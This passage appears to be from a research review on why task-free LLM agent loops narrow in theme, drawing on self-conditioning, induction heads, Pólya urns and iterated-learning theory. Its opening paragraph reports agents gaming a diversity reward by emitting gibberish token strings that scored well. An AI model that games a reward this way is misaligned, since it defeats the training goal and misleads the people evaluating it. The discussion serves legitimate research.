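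The rule doesn't require messages to make sense. A string of broken tokens resembles ordinary conversation much less than a thoughtful reply on a new subject does, so gibberish was an easy way to score well, and the penalty was apparently too weak to prevent it. In one run, the messages were full of variations on "next step" in English and Chinese. In another, the word "mathematical" kept recurring among fragments of code.

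Most of the gain in distance within runs came early. The first ten rounds raised it by 0.40 over the untrained model, while the second ten added only 0.09, which wasn't significant. Vocabulary stopped growing early because each run kept reusing a small stock of tokens. The stock differed from run to run, so the distance between runs rose by 0.26, the only significant increase in between-run distance in any of the experiments. Kong and colleagues leave open the possibility that a reward that also scored coherence would have done better.

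### How much narrowing there is

"Semantic collapse" is too strong a name for these results. The Vendi Score fell by only 0.020, and the distance from the opening rose a little and then levelled off. Kong and colleagues mostly found that the agents never went far. A flat curve alone can't show whether their range shrank. The main evidence that it narrowed over time is a moderate fall in the effective number of topics.

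The runs also didn't all settle in the same place. When Kong and colleagues clustered each model's ten-round stretches, a stretch's cluster depended more on which run it came from than on whether it came early or late. Some clusters appeared in several runs and others in only one. This looks partly like lock-in, with each run staying in a region determined by its early history. However, the regions were close together, with their centres an average of 0.162 apart.

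Unfortunately, the study reports little about what the agents discussed, except for Phi-4's two clusters, both of which appeared in all three runs. Typical words in one cluster include "clarify", "context" and "guidance", and in the other "feedback", "engagement" and "implement". Although Phi-4's agents had been told that they existed in an infinite space without rules, they used the language of assistants and planning meetings.

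### Whether different models share a destination

The two studies had largely similar results. Different models moved in some of the same directions but remained distinguishable at the end. In the debates, average agreement rose from 0.28 in the early turns to 0.69 in the late ones, on a scale from −1 to 1, while rebuttals and negative language declined. Agreement rose for all six models in the detailed results, including Grok, which remained the least agreeable. In the topic-free runs, all four models that Kong and colleagues examined shifted from making statements towards asking questions. They diverged on other dimensions, with DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.6 Luna moving towards collectivist language and GPT-4-mini and Phi-4 towards individualist language.

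The five models became slightly easier to tell apart over time, if anything. The classifier that Kong and colleagues trained to recognise them was right 93% of the time in the first 200 rounds and 99% in the last 200. If the models had been converging with one another, its accuracy should have fallen. Style may account for part of this result, but the models did not merge completely.

A mixed group doesn't cover the combined range of its models either. In the debates, mixed pairs usually ended closer together than the same models did in self-play. A trio of GPT-4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Phi-4 had a late diversity of 0.249, while groups made up of only one of those models had values from 0.219 to 0.405. Mixing may still help with other problems, such as bias. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* reports that small individual biases can grow when agents debate a decision,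 and that using different agents dampens the effect. However, a group can avoid a biased answer without covering more subjects.

Groups that have a task can also lose variety. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues studied agents that generate ideas together. Stronger, highly aligned models gave better individual ideas but added less and less variety, and groups in which some agents had authority over others produced ideas with a narrower range of meanings. A group with a leader may therefore adopt the leader's themes, much as Claude Haiku's partners picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation.

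Neither of the two main studies tests whether different models reach the same subject from different opening topics. Ko and Geiping varied the opening topic but removed topic from their measurements. Kong and colleagues left it in, but they began all 15 of their long runs with the same instruction. A pair of different models that starts with zoos and another that starts with corporate tax may both end up discussing their own conversation, but so far the only evidence for this comes from selected transcripts.

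## How a model's own output narrows what it writes next

One explanation for narrowing is self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier output becomes part of its later input. This happens whether an agent runs alone, in a pair or in a group, and it doesn't require any change to the model's weights.

### From a chance word to a theme

Each token that a language model writes becomes part of the text that determines the probabilities for the next one. Suppose an agent with no task is equally likely to open with tides, chess or birds, and it happens to open with tides. Words like "moon" and "shore" then become more likely, because they often appear near "tides" in the training text. After a few sentences, the context holds a dozen words about the sea and none about chess. When the agent next chooses a subject, it could still pick chess, but the chance choice of tides at the start has made tides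 more likely, and writing about tides again would make the subject more likely still.

Up to a point, this is simply what makes text coherent, but a task-free loop has no user to change the subject.

The most direct evidence comes from repeated words and sentences. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) introduced the term "self-reinforcement effect" to describe how a sentence becomes more probable each time it appears in the context. The effect was stronger for sentences that already had a high probability. Most sentences a model writes are of this kind, so they should reinforce themselves more than sentences from another source would. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023), ten repeats made a sentence much more probable in every model tested, and a single repeated token was enough to start the reinforcement.

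*Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) describes an experiment with models that listen and talk at the same time. The experimenters inserted the word "purple", which hadn't come up before, and counted how often the model used it over the next 20 seconds. More insertions led to more uses. In runs that fell into a loop without any insertion, the word that came to dominate was already becoming more frequent before the loop began.

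However, repeating a word more times doesn't always make it more likely to appear again. *When More Becomes Less* (2026) measured a word's probability one clause after a block of repetitions, rather than immediately after. In all 13 models, the probability rose with the number of copies and then fell. A theme has to persist over much longer distances than one clause, so results for immediate repetition may overstate how strongly a theme reinforces itself.

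A theme can also persist without any particular word recurring. The closest controlled test of this kind of persistence concerns mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary assigning numbers to five-letter words, then asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. The researchers edited the chat history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Accuracy also fell somewhat with a fully correct history, so context length explains part of the decline but not all of it.

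Larger models were no less prone to this, but models that reason before answering were unaffected by their earlier mistakes. Reasoning may not help newer agents move away from an early theme, though, because a choice of subject, unlike a running total, has no right answer that the model can work out afresh.

### Components that continue a pattern

Induction heads are a known part of the mechanism behind repetition. Language models contain many attention heads, components that carry information from some earlier tokens to the current position. An induction head is one that continues a pattern from earlier in the context. If token B followed token A earlier, and A has just appeared again, the head makes B more likely to come next.

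Suppose the context contains "quiet archive" and the model has just written "quiet" again. The process has three steps:

1. In an earlier layer of the network, a head at the position of "archive" looks one token back and records that "quiet" came before.
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the new "quiet" searches for positions with that record and finds "archive".
3. The head raises the score of "archive" as the next token.

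*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that this takes two layers because nothing at the position of "archive" connects it to the second "quiet" until the first head has finished copying.

Literal copying of this sort could produce a verbatim loop, but staying on a theme requires a looser kind of copying. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argues that the same heads play a major part in how large models learn from context in general. If so, they might help a model continue with a subject or a kind of sentence, as well as repeat a phrase.

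Other heads reduce copying. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes copy suppression heads, which help stop a model from completing "All's fair in love and" with another "love". Whether a model falls into a loop may therefore depend on the balance between heads that copy and heads that suppress copying. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises one account in which degenerate repetition begins when induction heads outweigh the other heads in determining the output.

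### Looking for the mechanism in long runs

Kong and colleagues looked for signs of this process in their group simulations, first in the transcripts and then inside a model.

They took two sets of words from the first 40 rounds of each run's transcript: the most common words, which together made up a tenth of the text, and the rarest, which made up another tenth. They then recorded when each word last appeared. In the last ten of 200 rounds, 92.2% of the common words were still in use, compared with 17.4% of the rare ones. The share was higher for common words in every run.

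Kong and colleagues interpret this as the loss of improbable material through feedback, but much of it could happen without any feedback. A word counts as surviving only if it occurs in the final ten rounds. A word that appeared once in the first 40 rounds and kept the same average rate would have only about a 22% chance of occurring in the final ten. For a word that appeared twice, the chance is 39%. Some of the loss may well be real, but Kong and colleagues don't compare it with a baseline of this kind, although they did so for vocabulary growth. New words also kept appearing throughout the runs, so new rare words partly replaced the old ones.

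For the second analysis, the researchers ran selected rounds of the transcripts through Llama 3 8B, whose internal activity they could inspect. They had already identified its induction heads by giving it repeated sequences of random tokens. They searched the transcripts for tokens that had appeared earlier in the same round, usually followed by the same token each time, and found 759 cases.

At these points, the four strongest induction heads gave 21.4% of their attention to places where the usual successor had followed, and 12.9% to matched places where something else had. The usual successor scored an average of 3.92 higher than the alternatives, which makes it roughly 50 times as likely. It was the model's top prediction in 61.1% of events and among the top ten in 84.1%. Its score tended to be higher in rounds where the heads attended more to it (a correlation of 0.62). This attention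 grew slightly stronger over the run, although the trend was only just significant (p = 0.038).

Kong and colleagues call this a "candidate mechanism", which seems right. The word that usually follows another in a conversation is often the one that usually follows it in English generally. A model would predict "you" after "thank" even without induction heads, so the 61.1% doesn't measure copying alone. The events also occur within single rounds, while the narrowing took place over hundreds of rounds. Llama was reading finished transcripts, so the results show how it processes repetition but not what made the original models write as they did. A stronger test would switch off the induction heads during a live run and check whether its themes stay broader.

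Other work also gives reasons for caution about attributing repetition to pattern-copying alone. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, had Pythia models continue the openings of 16,000 human-written sentences, always choosing the most probable token. The output fell into repetition 82% of the time. They then produced the same loops by pasting the repeated passage into the prompt twice. The output was identical, but the attention heads producing it differed. In the natural loops, many heads each contributed a little, and the heads shared with the copied loops became fully active only after two repetitions. Something else may therefore start a loop before pattern-copying takes over. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) examined neurons that drive repetition and found no strong alignment with induction heads in Pythia and LLaMA, but some overlap in Gemma.

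### One model alone, and a model without its memory

If self-conditioning causes narrowing, a model should narrow even when it runs alone. Kong and colleagues ran four models alone, with three runs of 200 rounds each, and the runs did level off. No model differed significantly from its three-copy group in how far it travelled. The levelling-off therefore doesn't require conversation between agents. Self-conditioning would explain this, but so would each model having a limited range of things to say when nobody asks for anything.

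Another of their experiments fits the second explanation better. When they switched off long-term memory for GPT-4-mini, each copy could read less of the group's earlier text. If that text had been keeping the runs narrow, they should have become more varied. The vocabulary grew, but the range of meanings did not broaden, either within runs or between them. The test isn't decisive, because the copies could still read the most recent rounds, but it suggests that a model can stay within a narrow range even when much of its history is missing.

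### Loops that carry only the latest text

A loop can narrow even in a transmission chain, where there is no accumulated history to copy from. Wang and colleagues showed this by having eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences for 15 rounds. To measure alternation between two forms, they compared each version with the one two steps earlier and calculated the share of the text that would have to change to make them match. The score is one minus the average share, so a perfect two-step cycle scores 1. Llama 3 70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen2.5 7B 0.86.

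The models also became more predictable. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, fell over successive rounds. Reconstructing a version from its successor was hard at first, but by the end it was about as easy as producing the successor. The paraphrases that Wang and colleagues sampled at the same step also became more alike.

The models alternate between two forms because the instruction requires each paraphrase to differ from its input, which prevents them from settling on a single wording. The most probable wording that differs from the current version is usually close to the previous version. When the researchers required each paraphrase to differ from the previous two versions, the models cycled through three forms, as this explanation predicts. Other tasks that a model can easily reverse also produced two-step cycles, with scores of 0.87 for translating back and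 forth and 0.65 for making informal text formal.

The cycles were hard to break. Replacing 5% of the text with synonyms after each round lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, although swapping words lowered it to 0.62. The cycles were stable partly because the program generated ten candidates at each step and kept the most probable. Choosing among the candidates at random weakened the cycles.

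Feeding a model's output back to it doesn't always narrow what it writes. Tacheny ran two 50-step loops with DeepSeek-R1 8B, both starting from the sentence "Music has the power to connect people across cultures and generations." In one loop, Tacheny told the model to make the sentence slightly more natural while keeping its meaning, and in the other, to summarise the sentence and then negate its main idea "in an abstract way".

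| | Rewrite | Summarise and negate |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity to the previous step | Above 0.85 | Below 0.5 |
| Similarity to the opening sentence | About 0.75 | Mostly below 0.2 |
| Stable regions at the middle setting | Two (steps 0–18 and 21–50) | None |

Tacheny concludes that the instruction, not the model, determines whether a loop contracts or spreads. The evidence is thin because it comes from one model, one opening sentence and one run per instruction. The first instruction was also to preserve the meaning and the second was to change it, so the results mostly reflect the instructions. Still, the second loop is a clear counterexample to the idea that a model fed its own output must converge.

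Repeated negation didn't alternate between a claim and its opposite, probably because summarising and abstracting remove details that the next step can't restore. A task-free instruction such as "explore freely" doesn't specify whether the output should change or stay the same, so the model's own tendencies can have more influence.

### Long histories and summaries

Agents in use today can keep far more of their own text in context than the agents in these experiments could. *REMORY* (2026) puts current context windows at roughly 200,000 to a million tokens. But *Slipstream* (2026) reports that agent programs now routinely compact their context well before the window is full, and *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that summarizing an earlier summary can only discard more information.

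When an agent has a job to do, replacing its long history with a short summary seems to increase repetition. A simple reading of self-conditioning would suggest the opposite, because a summary leaves less to copy. *DeLoop* (2026) counts how often agents repeat actions they have already completed. On the CodeGym benchmark, Qwen3-8B did so in 29.0% of runs with its full history and in 57.3% with summaries. Gemini 3.1 Pro looped least with its full history but had the largest increase, 2.9-fold. The likely reason is that a full record helps the agent see what it has already done.

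Part of the increase may come from run length, since only long runs trigger a summary and long tasks produce more loops anyway. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of data-analysis agents, GPT-5.5 looped in 22% of runs on tasks of one to three steps and in 70% on tasks of eleven or more. The length of an earlier run on the same task predicted fairly well whether an agent would loop, but the agent's own habits predicted it no better than chance.

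The same study found that agents repeated actions for two reasons. Agents that tended to answer too early were mostly rechecking results that were still in their memory. Agents that tended to stop early were mostly fetching information again because a summary had dropped it. Neither kind of repetition looks much like an effect of the model's own earlier wording.

These are repeated actions, though, and a summary could affect themes differently. A summary that keeps the main subject and drops the asides would leave an agent with a less complete record of what it has done and make it more likely to stay on that subject. This is how the birds disappeared from the imaginary three-cycle run.

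### What reinforcement alone would produce

If self-conditioning makes every theme more likely each time it appears, that would explain why a run settles on a theme, but not why separate runs settle on the same one. In Pólya's urn, which starts with one red and one blue ball, each draw adds another ball of the colour drawn. The proportion of red balls settles over time, but at a value that varies from one urn to another.

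After two draws, the chance of two reds is $\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{2}{3} = \frac{1}{3}$, and the chance of two blues is the same. That leaves one third for one of each. The pattern continues. Any particular sequence of $n$ draws with $k$ reds has probability $k!\,(n-k)!/(n+1)!$, whatever the order. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ such sequences, so

$$P(k \text{ reds in } n \text{ draws}) = \binom{n}{k}\frac{k!\,(n-k)!}{(n+1)!} = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

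Every number of reds from 0 to $n$ is equally likely. In the long run, the share of red in each urn settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Pemantle (2007) notes in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* that people outside probability theory often need a long explanation before they accept that a process can have a random limit.

The narrowing is also fairly mild. If someone froze the urn and drew two balls, replacing the first before drawing the second, the chance of a match would be 1/2 at the start and 2/3 on average once the urn had settled. Other rules for adding balls lead to different results:

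| Rule | What happens in one run | Do separate runs agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Add one ball of the colour drawn | The share settles | No, any share is equally likely |
| Add one ball of the colour drawn and remove a ball at random | One colour takes over | No, either colour can win |
| Draw each colour in proportion to the square of its count | One colour eventually takes every draw | No, either colour can win |
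| After red, add 9 red and 1 blue; after blue, add 7 blue and 3 red | The share settles | Yes, always at 75% red |

The second rule is somewhat like a limited context window, where new text replaces old. The third is an example of the stronger feedback analysed in *Strongly reinforced Pólya urns with graph-based competition* (2014). Both rules narrow a run much more than the original urn does, but neither brings separate runs closer to agreement.

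Only the last urn has the same result every time. Reinforcement is still strong, since most of the added balls match the draw. But each draw also adds a few balls of the other colour, and a blue draw adds more red balls than a red draw adds blue ones. That small imbalance acts at every step and eventually outweighs any early lead that arose by chance. For language models, the equivalent would be a standing preference for some themes over others, which self-conditioning could amplify but doesn't create.

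The results for models running alone suggest that both processes may occur. Phi-4's solo runs ended up much closer to one another than its group runs did, which a chance early theme wouldn't explain. DeepSeek-V3's solo runs seem to have been further apart than its group runs, though the difference wasn't quite significant.

Short runs can't always distinguish lock-in from a common pull. Pemantle gives the example of an urn that gains 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and one of the other. In theory, every such urn ends at half red and half blue, but the pull is so weak that about 97% of the imbalance from the first draw would remain, on average, after a million draws. Anyone who stopped watching before then would see some urns that were nearly all red and others that were nearly all blue, and would reasonably conclude that they were not heading towards the same mix.

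## Iterated learning and the pull towards prior expectations

Reinforcement alone can't explain why separate agent runs settle on the same theme. One possible explanation, from the theory of iterated learning, is the expectations that a learner brings to each step. The theory also predicts where those expectations lead.

In iterated learning, each learner learns from data that an earlier learner produced, much as children learn a language from adults who learned it the same way. Researchers began to simulate this process in the late 1990s to find out why human languages share certain features. The main result of *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) is that if every learner follows the rules of probability, the first learner's data eventually have no effect, and the outcome depends only on the learners' prior expectations.

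### Why the chain returns to the prior

Each learner starts with a prior $p(h)$, the probability it gives to each hypothesis $h$ before seeing any data. It then receives data $d$ and applies Bayes' rule, which combines the prior with the probability of those data under each hypothesis:

$$p(h \mid d) = \frac{p(d \mid h)\,p(h)}{p(d)}$$

The learner draws one hypothesis at random from the resulting posterior distribution and uses it to produce data for the next learner.

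Suppose that at some point in the chain, the chance that a learner holds hypothesis $h$ is exactly $p(h)$. The chance that the next learner holds $h'$ is then

$$\sum_d p(h' \mid d) \sum_h p(d \mid h)\,p(h) = \sum_d p(h' \mid d)\,p(d) = \sum_d p(d \mid h')\,p(h') = p(h')$$

The second equality is Bayes' rule, and the third holds because the probabilities of all possible data add up to one. The distribution hasn't changed, so the prior is a stationary distribution of the chain. Griffiths and Kalish's intuitive explanation is that the opening data are a single piece of evidence, while the prior affects every step.

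A chain is certain to reach the prior from any starting point only under certain conditions:

- All learners have the same prior and produce data in the same way.
- Each learner sees only the previous learner's data.
- Learners judge the data by the process that really produced them.
- Each learner draws its hypothesis from the posterior.
- Every hypothesis can eventually lead to every other, and the chain doesn't alternate in a fixed rhythm.

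The last condition fails if transmission is perfect and no two hypotheses can produce the same data, in which case the chain keeps its first hypothesis forever.

Griffiths and Kalish use "prior" for everything that makes a hypothesis easier or harder for a learner to adopt, not only the learner's beliefs. For a language model, this would include the effects of training and, if every prompt contains it, the standing instruction.

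### An example with two themes

Suppose an agent writes about either tides or birds in each cycle and passes one short note to the next. Its prior is 0.6 for tides and 0.4 for birds. Each note has a 0.1 probability of reading as if it came from a cycle about the other theme.

If the note reads like tides, the posterior for tides is $0.54/(0.54+0.04) = 0.931$. If it reads like birds, the posterior for tides is $0.06/(0.06+0.36) = 0.143$. After a cycle about tides, the chance of tides again is $0.9 \times 0.931 + 0.1 \times 0.143 = 0.852$. After a cycle about birds, the chance of tides is $0.1 \times 0.931 + 0.9 \times 0.143 = 0.222$. The long-run share $s$ of cycles about tides satisfies $s = 0.852s + 0.222(1-s)$, so $s = 0.6$, which equals the prior.

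| Error | Chance of tides after tides | Chance of tides after birds | Long-run share of tides | Average stay on tides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.984 | 0.025 | 0.6 | 61 cycles |
| 0.1 | 0.852 | 0.222 | 0.6 | 7 cycles |
| 0.45 | 0.604 | 0.594 | 0.6 | 2.5 cycles |

Noise changes how quickly the chance of tides approaches 0.6, but not the limit itself. With an error of 0.45, the note contains almost no information, and a run that starts with birds has a 0.594 chance of tides after one step. With an error of 0.1, it takes ten steps to get that close to 0.6.

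The long-run share describes many runs at one moment, or one very long run. No single run settles permanently on one theme. With an error of 0.1, a run keeps switching between tides and birds, spending 60% of its cycles on tides. With an error of 0.01, switches are so rare that about 80% to 86% of ten-cycle runs, the length Szeider used, would keep their opening theme throughout. These runs would look locked in, although they would eventually switch if they continued.

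So for learners that sample from their posterior, the theorem predicts that different starting points lead to the same mix of themes. It predicts that a run narrows only if the prior itself favours just a few themes.

### Learners who always pick the likeliest hypothesis

The result changes if each learner chooses the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability. With an error rate of 0.1, the probability of tides after a note that reads like birds is only 0.143, so the agent writes about birds. The agent always follows the note, so the prior never affects its choice. The theme changes only when a note reads like the other theme, which is equally likely for both themes, so the long-run share of tides is 0.5.

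With an error of 0.45, the agent still gives tides a probability of 0.551 after reading a note that seems to be about birds. It now writes about tides whatever the note contains, so the share of tides is 1, even though the prior favours tides by only three to two. This starts when the error passes 0.4, the prior probability of birds.

Ambiguity has a similar effect. In the version Griffiths and Kalish analyse, some data fit both hypotheses equally well. If half of the notes were ambiguous and the rest had an error of 0.1, these maximising learners would write about tides 92% of the time, and a prior of 0.51 for tides would give the same result. Sampling learners would still converge to their prior.

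Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths (2007), in *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language*, point out that cultural transmission can shield the strength of an innate bias from natural selection. If a weak bias and a strong one lead to the same language, selection does little to favour either. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* similarly concludes that a feature found in nearly every language needn't reflect a strong constraint on learners. Likewise, a language model that ends every conversation on one theme may have only a slight preference for it in a single reply.

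The effect of the transmission bottleneck, the limit on how much of the previous learner's output each learner sees, also depends on whether learners sample or maximise. *Self domestication and the evolution of language* reports that random languages in the early simulations became compositional, building expressions from reusable parts, because such languages are easier to learn from a few examples. Griffiths and Kalish tested this with learners who gave half of their prior probability to four compositional languages and spread the other half over 256 arbitrary ones. Samplers ended with the same mix of languages however many examples they saw. Maximisers chose only compositional languages when they saw one example, but arbitrary ones also appeared when they saw ten.

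### Chains of people

People mostly behave as the theorem predicts, at least in simple tasks. In a laboratory test, 288 psychology students formed 32 chains of nine. Each student saw blue bars of various widths, guessed the height of the red bar that went with each, and then saw the correct answer. After 50 trials, the student made 50 guesses without feedback, and those guesses became the correct answers for the next student in the chain.

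The first student in each chain learned a positive, negative, U-shaped or random relationship between the width of a blue bar and the height of a red one. In 28 of the 32 chains, the guesses settled within a few generations on a positive relationship, which earlier experiments had found people tend to expect. Three chains settled on a negative relationship, and one chain hadn't settled after nine generations.

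Two of those three exceptions had begun with the opposite relationship. The prior may give that relationship some weight, or nine generations may have been too few to remove the influence of the starting point. With so few exceptions, it is hard to tell.

The same person can supply every link in a chain. In *Using category structures to test iterated learning as a method*, Griffiths, Christian and Kalish describe a design in which a participant's response on one trial can generate what that participant sees next. This is the closest human parallel to a single agent running in a loop, though a person may remember the earlier trials.

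### Drawing out a model's expectations

If a chain ends at the learner's prior, researchers can run one to find out what the learner expects. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) did this with GPT-4 in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*. Each prompt contained data that a program generated from the model's previous answer.

For example, the program gives GPT-4 a man's current age and asks how long he will live. It then picks a random age between 1 and the predicted lifespan and asks again. Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each question, at a temperature of 1. For lifespans, cake baking times and four other everyday quantities, GPT-4's most common answers matched those from human chains, although Zhu and Griffiths compared them by eye. They also asked about events with no known answer, such as the arrival of superhuman AI. Its median predicted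 date was 2042, from chains seeded with dates up to 2200.

If these distributions are GPT-4's priors, they should predict its answers to new questions. Results from a task about cause and effect give modest support for this. When the cause produced the effect, the distributions predicted GPT-4's answers slightly better than a flat prior did. When the cause prevented the effect, their predictions correlated more strongly with the answers than the flat prior's did, but their average error was slightly larger.

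In the coin-flip chains, GPT-4 received the number of heads in ten flips and predicted the number in 100 more. The program used that prediction to generate the next ten flips. The chains drifted towards nearly all heads or nearly all tails, as chains with human participants had. Zhu and Griffiths interpret this pattern as GPT-4's prior, which would assign most of its probability to heavily biased coins.

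Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, offer another explanation. Suppose a model has no prior expectations about coins and repeats the proportion it sees, so that 3 heads in 10 becomes 30 in 100. The next ten flips, drawn at that rate, might contain 4 heads by chance, and the model then repeats that proportion instead. Every chain eventually reaches 0 or 10 heads and stays there, and one that starts with 3 heads in 10 has a 30% chance of ending at all heads. Cui and Yu use the term "false prior" for a prior wrongly inferred from such endpoints.

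Cui and Yu varied the starting point, because it should have no lasting effect on a chain that samples from a fixed posterior but should affect one that copies. GPT-4o mini behaved like a copying chain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B gave consistent results from every start, but these weren't U-shaped, as the Claude models centred on half heads and Llama favoured low numbers. On lifespans, all six models tested converged to similar distributions from different starts. Whether a chain matches the theorem therefore depends on the question as well as the model. GPT-4 was not among the six, so its U-shape remains unexplained.

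Varying the starting point can rule out convergence to a prior but can't confirm it, as GPT-4o's results show. Its chains reached all heads from every start, apparently because it avoided predicting zero heads, which left all heads as the only outcome where a chain could get stuck. That endpoint reflects this quirk more than any belief about coins. Similarly, if an agent loop reaches the same theme from every opening, that theme needn't be the one to which the model initially gave the highest probability.

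Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, infer a model's prior without an iterated loop, using the probabilities it assigns to possible answers in a single reply. In one experiment, they asked models which of 26 alphabet shifts had encoded random strings of letters. No answer was better than any other, but Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models still preferred some shifts, and the pattern differed between models. Researchers could measure single-reply preferences for themes in the same way and compare them with the themes of long runs. The two should match if agents sample, whereas a slight preference that grows over the run would mean that something is amplifying it.

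### Do models update like Bayesian learners?

Zhu and Griffiths say the main limitation of their method is its assumption that models behave approximately like Bayesian learners. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested this assumption with data whose order carries no information, such as coin flips. If a Bayesian learner generates further flips from its own predictions and updates on them, its prediction should stay the same on average, because the generated flips contain no new information. This is called the martingale property. Falck and colleagues found violations of it in three experiments and concluded that the models' learning from context isn't Bayesian.

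This failure matters especially for agent loops because an agent's own notes are much like invented data. A model without the martingale property could drift in one direction just by processing its own output, even if its first replies were evenly balanced.

Newer models do much better if they can reason first. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked models to identify fictional proteins from a series of measurements and compared their stated probabilities with the exact posterior. Without reasoning, the models' final probability for the correct protein was over 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian agent's. With reasoning, recent open models came close to the exact posterior, and Gemini 2.5 Pro handled a version with no exact formula by writing a simulation.

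These models can evidently apply Bayes' rule when a task calls for it and the prompt supplies the prior. But an agent deciding what to write about next has no such task and needn't choose its theme that way. Even a model that calculated the posterior might pick the most likely option, which would make it a maximiser.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) supports the narrower claim that when researchers train a model on a known mixture of tasks, its behaviour matches the best Bayesian strategies for that mixture. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) adds that such results don't prove that a model answering an ordinary prompt is doing Bayesian inference. Perez and colleagues avoid the question in their transmission chains by treating an attractor as the fixed point of a repeated process. They think it may be a problem to assume that models have priors as people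 do.

### From the chain to an agent loop

The theory maps onto an agent loop fairly naturally:

| Iterated learning | Agent loop |
|---|---|
| Learner | One call to the model |
| Data | The notes, summary or history in the prompt |
| Hypothesis | The theme |
| Prior | What the model tends to write about, given the standing instruction |
| Bottleneck | The context window or memory summary |

The hypothesis is the weakest part of the mapping because a learner in the theorem tries to infer what produced the data, while a task-free agent chooses what to write. One way to connect them is to treat the model as inferring what kind of document it is in and then continuing it. A few notes on continuity and identity would be evidence for a philosophical document, so the model would write more philosophy. Griffiths and Kalish also show that the produced data follow the same long-run pattern if learners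 average over all hypotheses instead of choosing one, so the model needn't commit to a single theme internally.

In the experiments with GPT-4, an outside program generated each new set of data by a known rule, whereas an agent writes its own notes, and nobody knows the probability that a note on one theme will lead to another. The condition that all learners share a prior also does not hold in mixed play.

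It is also unclear whether an agent is closer to a sampler or a maximiser. A low temperature, like the one Szeider used, makes word choice nearly deterministic, but choosing the most likely word each time doesn't necessarily produce the most likely theme. GPT-4o mini behaved almost deterministically even at a temperature of 1.

Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef (2024), in *Searching for Structure*, ran an experiment closer to the maximising case. Copies of Llama 3 70B, always choosing the most likely token, learned invented languages from their prompts and used them to communicate. Passing the languages from one generation to the next made them easier to learn, but could also produce degenerate vocabularies unlike human ones. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) cites an argument that the need to be expressive may prevent this. A task-free agent has no listener who needs to tell its messages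 apart, so it is probably under less pressure to be expressive.

### What more memory should change

An agent that keeps its whole history breaks the condition that each learner sees only the previous output. Suppose the imaginary agent chose its theme from everything it had written, treating each note as evidence. Its posterior would become more and more certain, and eventually it would stop changing theme, which is lock-in. About 60% of runs would end permanently on tides and 40% on birds. Pólya's urn is the same process for a Bayesian learner who starts with no idea of the proportion of red balls and treats its own draws as data.

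The opening matters much more in this case. If each run began with an outside text that seemed to be about birds, only 14% of runs would ever settle on tides. With one note per cycle, that text's influence would fade, and the share of runs on tides would return to 60%.

Intermediate amounts of memory make each theme last longer. If every cycle passed on three notes instead of one, with an error of 0.1, runs would stay on tides for an average of 24 cycles rather than about 7. For samplers, more memory should therefore make each run steadier and increase the differences between runs, but leave the overall share of each theme unchanged. For maximisers, it can also weaken the prior's influence. With an error of 0.45, passing on three notes would lower the long-run share of tides from 1 to 0.90.

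Existing runs loosely fit these predictions. Group simulations by Kong and colleagues showed signs of lock-in, and separate runs became more alike when the agents lost their long-term memory, though the samples were small.

*Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (2026) describes a chain of four identical agents that answered the same question in turn, each seeing all the earlier agents' reasoning. Each agent gave more lopsided probabilities than the one before, although it had no new facts. The agents seem to have treated repeated reasoning as new evidence. This too resembles lock-in, but a steady pull towards one stereotype would produce the same pattern. The two could be told apart only if different chains leaned in different directions.

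The best evidence on summaries as a bottleneck comes from agents with a task. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, built 56 small text games with hidden rules. A single agent played eight games in a row ("lives") and kept its whole history. In a chain, eight agents played one life each and passed on only a note of up to 300 characters. All six models did worse in the chain. After eight lives, the chain reached the level that the single agent had reached after two and a half to four.

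Liu then changed what the writer of each note could see. These are GPT-6.1 Sol's average scores in the later lives, out of five, on the ten games where the chain cost it most:

| What passes to the next agent | Score |
|---|---|
| A 300-character note, written from the previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| A 300-character note, written from the record of every life so far | 3.47 |
| The full record, with no note | 4.29 |

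Most of the loss came from summarising summaries, not from the 300-character limit. Extending the ordinary note to 1,500 characters also raised the score, to 3.83, probably because it left room for observations that no single agent could yet explain. Instructions to revise the old note or keep a structured list had little effect.

The chain lost evidence, as the theory predicts for a narrow bottleneck, but it still did better than an uninformed agent. Over all 56 games, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.96 with no information, 3.77 in the later lives of the chain and 4.41 with its full history. Its notes retained a correct fact 89% of the time and repeated a wrong one 60% of the time. Liu doesn't report whether the model would have guessed the same wrong facts before playing. If it would have, that would be the clearest sign of a pull towards the prior.

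Every life also gave the chain new evidence from the game, and even a little outside evidence can move a chain far from its prior. Suppose the one-note agent, with an error of 0.1, also received one outside observation per cycle, and this observation pointed to birds 90% of the time. The long-run share of tides would fall from 60% to 24%.

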